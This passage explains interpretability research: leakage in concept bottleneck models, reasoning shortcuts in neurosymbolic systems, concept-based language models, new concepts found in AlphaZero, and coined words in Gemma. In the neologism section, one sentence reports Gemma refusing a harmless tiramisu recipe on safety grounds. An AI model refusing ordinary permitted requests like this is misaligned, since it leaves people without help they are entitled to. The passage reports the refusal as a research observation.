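The "expert" corrections evidently contained mistakes, and making more corrections reduced the benefit. So people should probably correct only the concepts they are sure about.

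### Extra information in the scores

Joint training changes the concept scores to improve the answers, so the scores can carry information that the concepts' names don't suggest. This is called *leakage*, and it can be complete even when every concept looks right.

Suppose a bank trains a joint model on its past decisions, which refused everyone from the north of the city and accepted everyone else. The only concept is "low income", and half the applicants in each area have one. The application form includes the postcode, so the concept network could learn these scores:

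| | Lives in the north | Lives elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.95, refused | 0.75, accepted |
| Not low | 0.25, refused | 0.05, accepted |

All four scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so the model identifies low incomes perfectly. A flexible final stage can also reproduce every past decision, because the exact score reveals the postcode. The model then refuses poor applicants from the north but accepts equally poor people from elsewhere. If the bank tells a refused applicant from the north that her low income was the cause, she has no reason to doubt it.

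An auditor can expose this with an intervention that replaces the scores with the true values, 1 for a low income and 0 otherwise. The final stage will probably treat 1 like 0.95 and 0 like 0.05. It will then refuse everyone with a low income and accept everyone else, and its agreement with past decisions will fall from 100% to 50%.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) reports an almost equally extreme case in real networks. The researchers trained two models on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, one with λ at 0.1 and the other at 0.01. Both got practically every concept and answer right, so ordinary accuracy figures would not have distinguished them. The researchers then replaced all the scores with the true concept values. The first model did as well as a final stage trained on true values, but the second did 67 percentage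 points worse.

A large drop after correct interventions is good evidence of leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. Parisini and colleagues therefore also measure leakage directly, by comparing the learned score with the true concept:

leakage = [I(score, answer) − I(concept, answer)] / H(answer)

I is the *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the initial uncertainty about the answer. Negative values count as zero. In the bank's data, knowing whether someone has a low income does not reduce uncertainty about the decision, so the second term is 0. The exact score determines the decision, so the first term equals H and the leakage is 1, the maximum. A similar formula applies to scores that reveal other concepts.

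Across eight datasets, the first measure correlated with the damage done by interventions at between 0.49 and 0.84, so it is informative but not a substitute for trying the interventions. Estimating the quantities from data is also not straightforward. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different measure and report that its stability depends on which classifier they use to calculate it.

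Leakage often starts when a concept is missing. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy image, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts. If the image contains any hint of spread, the model can learn to encode it in the aggressiveness score. A doctor who corrects that score would then unknowingly remove the hint.

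One remedy is to train the final stage independently and pass it only 0 or 1 for each concept, so that the decimals can't carry extra information. The bank's model would then be right only half the time, but the bank would at least learn that income doesn't explain its decisions. Many designers have instead loosened the restriction to gain accuracy. *Concept embedding models* replace each score with a vector, which leaves much more room for other information. Parisini and colleagues found both kinds of leakage in them, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also warns that they may be less interpretable than the plain version.

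### A logic program that reasons over learned symbols

The final stage of a concept bottleneck model learns how to combine the concepts. In many *neurosymbolic* models, people instead write this stage as logical rules, and a neural network supplies the symbols the rules apply to. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a standard exercise, adding two handwritten digits shown in pictures.

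The network does not have to commit itself to one reading of each picture. Suppose it gives the first picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and 10% of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 2 and 20% of being a 7. The logic program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that give each sum:

- **5:** 3 + 2, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
- **10:** 3 + 7 or 8 + 2, which have probability 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26
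- **15:** 8 + 7, which has probability 0.02

The explanation for the answer 5 is that the model read a 3 and a 2. If the correct sum for a training example is 10, training makes digit pairs that add up to 10 more likely. Nobody has to label the individual digits, which is one of the method's main advantages.

The rules also restrict what the model can output. If a rule requires a car to stop at a red light, a model of this kind can't recognise a red light with certainty and still decide to drive on. Some other neurosymbolic designs use the rules only during training, to penalise answers that break them. The trained network then answers without the rules, so it can still break one, and there is no logical trace to inspect.

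Keeping the logic in the model can take a lot of computation. Two pictures of digits have 100 possible combinations, and ten pictures have ten billion. Programs can often avoid checking each one, for instance by grouping combinations that lead to the same result. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, a paper from a specialist workshop, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) still count the amount of computation as one of the field's two major challenges. But they object to the claim that such systems can't scale at all, and cite approximate methods that handle thousands of interacting amino acids in protein design.

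### Right sums, wrong digits

The other major challenge that Marra and colleagues name is making sure that the network and the rules use the symbols with the same meaning. Marconato and colleagues show how this can fail with only two training examples:

- A picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5, with the sum 9
- A picture of a 3 and a picture of a 2, with the sum 5

A network could learn to read these digits correctly, but it could also read every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4. It would still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, in which the answers are right and obey the rules but the symbols have the wrong meanings. The error appears when the model sees a 4 next to a 2, which it reads as 3 + 4, and answers 7 instead of 6.

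There are many such shortcuts. The digits for the first example can be any pair that adds up to 9, which gives ten possibilities, and there are six for the second. More training examples reduce the number of readings that fit:

| Sums in the training data | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | 60 |
| The same, and 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 |
| The same, and 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 |

More pictures of a 4 next to a 5 would not help, because they would all fit the same wrong readings. Whether the data rule out those readings depends on which combinations of digits they contain. The usual version of the exercise contains every pair of digits, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that it is provably free of shortcuts. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) sets up a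 harder version with only a few sums, then adds others, such as 0 + 2 = 2, to test whether they lead networks to the right digits.

Weaker training data can make the problem worse. Marra and colleagues describe a variant with three pictures, in which the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. The model can always satisfy this rule by reading every picture as 0.

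Real tasks rarely come with every combination. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should, but the explanation is "red light, so stop" even when the light is green and someone is crossing. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle that is allowed to pass red lights when the road is clear of pedestrians, because the vehicle would treat the person crossing as a red light and keep driving.

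This explanation is faithful to the logic, because the program did apply the rule for red lights. But the logic program only matches symbols, as MYCIN did, so it can't detect that the network uses a symbol for the wrong thing. Someone has to compare the symbols with the pictures to find that out. Marconato and colleagues review several ways to make shortcuts less likely, and conclude that designing an effective method that doesn't need a lot of labelling remains an open problem.

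The bank's model identified low incomes correctly, but its score also contained information about the postcode. The car's red-light symbol carried no extra information but had the wrong name. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove the postcode information but would not correct a wrong name. Checking whether each symbol is correct would reveal the wrong name, but it would miss the postcode information because the bank's model labelled incomes correctly.

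### Language models with named concepts

A language model needs more concepts than a model that classifies birds or digits, because it has to write about almost anything. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) examined Steerling-8B, which they describe as the largest concept-based model available. The company Guide Labs built it with about 33,000 supervised concepts, tied to labels during training, and about 101,000 unsupervised concepts without labels.

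The researchers measured which small changes to the input would affect each prediction of the next word or word fragment, and how far the most active supervised concepts could account for those effects. A result of 0 would mean that the prediction depended entirely on those concepts, and 1 that it didn't depend on them at all. The result fell below 0.1 once they included about 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the supervised ones. They applied a similar test to the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and consistently got more than 0.8.

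This is good evidence that the supervised concepts contribute to Steerling's computation. It doesn't show that they account for all of it, because the researchers left the 101,000 unsupervised concepts out of the calculation. The researchers also used an internal state of the model as a stand-in for its predictions.

Even if the result is right, 500 concepts are too many for anyone to use as an explanation. In the studies by Ramaswamy and colleagues, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. Reading all 500 at five seconds each would take over 40 minutes and explain only one word of the model's answer. The reader would also have to work out how the concepts combine, since changing one may matter less than changing several related ones.

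Barbiero and colleagues tried keeping only the 16 most active concepts. The prediction then depended on exactly those 16, but the model became worse at predicting text. They present this as a demonstration, not a practical setting. Without this restriction, a list of the 16 strongest concepts would be easy to read but would omit most of the concepts the prediction depends on.

To measure the loss in accuracy, the researchers trained several very small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The plain bottleneck model's perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model, so a list of which concepts apply is evidently not enough information to predict the next word.

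Adding a *residual*, a second path that carries whatever the concepts miss, removed most of this disadvantage. Barbiero and colleagues write in their abstract that such models match ordinary ones "without making any compromise on interpretability", but in their detailed results they report closing most of the gap, not all of it.

The claim about interpretability also needs qualifying, because an unrestricted residual can replace the concepts in making predictions. In these experiments, it reduced the effect of changing a concept to about a third of that in the plain bottleneck model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such a bypass as a source of leakage. Barbiero and colleagues therefore train the concept path separately, so that the residual can't interfere with it, and encourage the full model to respond to concept changes as the concept path would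 alone. Changing a concept then had roughly twice the effect it had with the unrestricted residual.

The residual can still decide the outcome. Suppose the bank used such a model, and the concept path gave an applicant +1 for her income and employment while the residual gave her −3 because of her postcode. The total is −2, so the model refuses her. The bank could report exactly how much her income had counted, and changing her income would have the stated effect. But the reason for the refusal would be in the residual, which has no named concepts.

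### Accuracy and labels against faithfulness

How much a bottleneck hurts a model's performance depends mainly on whether people can list what matters. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models lost no accuracy on x-rays, where doctors had already agreed on ten concepts, and one of them needed only about a quarter of the x-rays to do as well as the ordinary network. The tiny language models did much worse with a bottleneck even though it had 623 concepts, so a longer list doesn't guarantee good performance.

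Labelling can be a bigger drawback than lost accuracy. Labelling 112 attributes in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements. The labels in this dataset were also unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of the same species the same labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for all crows. This corrects mistakes, but the model then learns what a species usually looks like instead of what is visible in each photograph.

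Several recent methods get the concept labels from another AI model. Barbiero and colleagues tested three models used for this by showing them copies of a picture in increasingly strong shades of red. The models often disagreed about which copy was redder, and two could change their answer when the pictures swapped places. For one of those two, comparing each picture with a series of examples sorted by redness gave a perfect ranking without further training. So automatic labels may be usable, but someone has to check them first, even for a concept as simple as "red".

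The advantage of a bottleneck model with no residual and no leakage is that the concepts in its explanations are used to calculate its decisions. If a bank using such a model tells an applicant that a low income led to the refusal, the income score was part of the calculation, and the bank can recalculate the decision with a different income score. Methods for finished networks can't guarantee this, because an income rule extracted from an ordinary network might match its decisions without being used to make them.

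However, the guarantee covers only the step from the concepts to the answer. Marra and colleagues likewise note that a neurosymbolic model's explanations are faithful to the symbolic computation but don't explain how the network produced its symbols. A score for "white eyebrow" might partly reflect the reeds behind the bird. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting birds of each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, while the joint and independent bottleneck models misidentified 48%. Using concepts helped, probably because many species share each concept, so the models saw it against many backgrounds. But 48% is still about twice the error rate these models had on ordinary photographs, so the backgrounds probably affected the concept scores too.

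The extra labelling seems well worth doing for a decision like grading an x-ray, where the list of concepts is short and experts already use it. A bank could also use a bottleneck if it checked for leakage, since a few recorded facts about income and employment should cover the legitimate reasons for refusing a loan. The case for bottlenecks is much weaker in general language models, which so far need either more concepts than anyone can read or a residual that nobody has named.

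## When people have no word for what the system has learned

A residual may contain things that people could name if they looked closely, but it may also contain something that no human word fits. An explanation limited to known words will then use the nearest one, and the listener can't tell that the word isn't quite right.

Suppose a bank's network rejects applicants whose spending follows a certain pattern over the month that no loan officer has noticed. The bank explains the network's decisions using a list of concepts that includes "late payments". Most people with this spending pattern have paid late at some point, so the bank tells one applicant that it rejected her because of late payments. She pays every bill on time for a year, but her spending pattern stays the same, and the network rejects her again.

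Familiar labels can mislead researchers too. In 2017 OpenAI found a unit in one of its networks that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that the unit probably differs in systematic ways from what people mean by sentiment, and that the name makes this easy to forget.

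### Noticing that a word is missing

The symbolic interface that Kambhampati and colleagues propose detects a gap in its vocabulary when it has ruled out every concept on its list. A concept that almost fits takes longer to rule out. Suppose a move in a game has a requirement with no name, and "near a wall" happens to be true in 95% of the states where the move works. The system rules out "near a wall" once a sample shows the move working away from a wall. After ten independent samples, the wrong concept is still on the list 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but after 100 samples it is there only 0.6% of the time. Ruling out concepts takes longer when the classifiers that detect them are unreliable.

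Another check is to look for two cases that match on every known concept but get different decisions. The bank could look for two applicants with the same income, employment and payment history, one accepted and one refused. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, one such pair proves that no combination of those concepts determines the decision. Failing to find a pair wouldn't prove that the list of known concepts is complete.

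Kambhampati and colleagues expect gaps in a system's concepts to be especially hard to detect when the system uses those concepts to interpret what a person does. For example, someone might steer a delivery robot around a lawn to protect the grass. If the robot has concepts for "quiet street" and "short route" but not for "lawn", it may infer that she likes quiet streets. They suggest that the system always keep some uncertainty about such inferences.

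Once a system has detected a gap, it can ask the user for the missing concept. Kambhampati and colleagues propose using a saliency map to show the user which part of the scene matters, so she can suggest a relevant word. The robot could highlight the grass, and she would say "lawn" and supply some examples.

This fails if the user has no word either, which they think may happen with systems that outperform people. The system then has to teach her a new concept, perhaps with methods from tutoring software. They call all of these repairs *vocabulary reconciliation*, a term that also covers correcting a word that the person and the system use differently.

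### Human concepts in a self-taught chess program

Chess is a good place to look for concepts that people lack, because programs play it much better than people do. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without data from human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) first looked for concepts that people already have. They used measures from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained linear probes to predict each concept's value from the network's activations.

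The probes predicted many of the concepts well. They often did badly for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. Accuracy typically stopped rising about halfway through the network's 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be choosing a move or computing something that isn't on the list of concepts they tested.

Some of the matches were only approximate. As AlphaZero got stronger, its activations first became better at predicting Stockfish's measure of threats, then worse. The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The network had apparently already allowed for the capture, so the probe had found something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it.

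### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero's choices

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had searched.

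They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that could account for the choice. Here is a made-up example with two numbers per position:

| | Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| After the first move | [2, 1] | [1, 3] |
| After the second move | [3, 2] | [1, 0] |

The first number is higher in the chosen continuation both times, while the second is higher only once. So the concept vector could be [1, 0], which gives scores of 2 and 3 for the chosen continuation and 1 and 1 for the rejected one. The real vectors have thousands of numbers, so many concept vectors would fit. The researchers preferred vectors with few non-zero numbers and added more rejected continuations to rule out coincidences. They also looked for the reverse pattern, in which AlphaZero chooses a continuation to avoid something.

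This produces many candidates, including familiar concepts and ones that apply to only a single position. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was tested on whether it chose the finished version's moves in others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

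Students that trained on positions selected for a concept were quicker to learn how to play similar positions than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may have come from the selected positions being better for learning chess in general.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and separately from patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of every 1,000 original candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

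A concept can pass the novelty filter even if human players already understand it, because they may rarely use it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones. In one example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the black king's position, then retreats the bishop. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but the follow-up surprised the researchers. White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight to gain a long-term advantage.

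### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each studied three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. They first solved the puzzles without help, then saw the moves AlphaZero would play in the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

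| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from choosing AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to choosing it in 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. However, if each concept counts as one observation, the results (eight rises, three ties and two falls) can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The gain could still be significant, but the evidence would be weaker than reported. The researchers call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants.

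The larger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. All four grandmasters saw AlphaZero's solutions, so we don't know how much they would have improved just by practising. They may also have learned only to look for strange moves, though the researchers think this is less likely for players who routinely search for unusual ideas. Differences in difficulty between the two sets of puzzles could also have affected the results, although the researchers assigned the puzzles at random.

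A better comparison would include grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. The researchers made this kind of comparison for the student program but not for the grandmasters.

### Coining a word

The grandmasters learned the concepts without having names for them. Schut and colleagues say that a truly new concept may need a new term, since any description in existing words will resemble existing ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose creating such terms for language models.

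A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. To coin a word, the researchers add a new embedding and use the word in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer". They give each request two answers, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely by adjusting only the new embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the new word.

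They used most of their words to teach the model a human concept, such as keeping to a given length. But they also coined a word, which we can call "good-M", for the model's own idea of a good answer. They had Gemma, an open model from Google, write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to the answers it wrote when asked for "extremely good-M" ones, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good-M" ones.

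When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not good-M", Gemma refused on safety grounds. This fits its scores, which were often lowest for refusals. A person could discover this preference by experimenting with the word, without knowing about the scores.

### A label without understanding

A new word explains nothing to someone who doesn't know what it means. If the bank called the spending rhythm its system had learned "drell" and told the applicant she had too much of it, the letter would be accurate but useless. To her, "drell" would be what Harnad calls an ungrounded symbol, one with no connection to the thing it refers to.

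Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. They think a new word works best when the concept is just beyond what the learner already knows, as it might be for a chess champion studying AlphaZero. They also argue that a short name lets people combine the concept with others, for example by asking for an answer that is good-M but short. They count the word as a success if the result is what the person wanted.

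That is evidence that the person can control the model, but controlling it doesn't require much understanding. A driver can use an accelerator without knowing how an engine works. Still, a name makes it easier to collect examples and compare observations, which could lead to understanding later. The bank's staff could look through cases of high "drell" and perhaps discover that these customers are paid weekly.

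The model itself might also be able to say what a word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained seven new words in a small Gemma model and asked it to describe them. To test a description, they put it in the request in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the difference between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each version reproduced:

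| What the word should cause | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average for all seven words | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions often worked but could still mislead people. The long description for wrong answers was a request for random words, incomplete sentences and spelling mistakes. Someone who read it would expect gibberish, although a clear and confident answer can also be wrong. Because gibberish is wrong too, the description got a high score on a test that measured only how wrong the answers were.

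Some synonyms worked only on models. In an earlier trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 43 sentences to 16, and it also shortened responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model. Few people would guess that "lack" means "brief", so a description that works on a model must be tested separately with people.

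### Examples or a definition

People can pass on a definition quickly, question it, and combine it with other ideas. But a definition has to use words the learner already knows, which makes a new concept seem more like familiar ones. Schut and colleagues describe one of their concepts roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that such labels oversimplify. A player who learned only this phrase would probably apply it to many positions where AlphaZero would do something else.

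Examples need no word for the concept, but they leave the learner to work out what they have in common, as Polanyi said of pointing. Four chess positions could illustrate many different ideas. Even after studying the examples, Schut and colleagues were unsure exactly what some of them had in common.

How language models learn from examples matters a great deal. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a property that people can't easily see. Using the word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the request included five examples instead. This is weak evidence about people, who can't adjust an embedding by training on thousands of examples.

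A teacher could combine both methods by giving a rough definition and then examples where it fails. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. This would help a player find out why a tempting alternative doesn't work, which a fixed set of solutions may not show.

### Telling a concept from its near neighbour

A test of whether someone has learned the machine's concept needs to include cases where that concept and the closest human concept give different answers. A high score on ordinary cases can be misleading, as it was for the income rule extracted from the bank's network.

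The queen sacrifice could test whether a player understands the example. According to Schut and colleagues, it works only because Black has moved a pawn and weakened the king's position. With the pawn on its original square, White would be lost. A player who has learned only that AlphaZero tends to sacrifice its queen would recommend the move whether or not the pawn had moved, while one who understands the example would recommend it only if the pawn had moved.

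The final test for the grandmasters contained only positions where the concepts they had studied applied. Adding positions where the ordinary move is best would identify players who had only learned to choose surprising moves. Teaching each player one concept and testing them on two would show whether the improvement was specific to the concept they had studied.

These tests would still concern only the moves. To check whether the player's idea matches something AlphaZero uses, researchers could weaken the concept's vector inside the network and ask the player to predict which of AlphaZero's moves will change.
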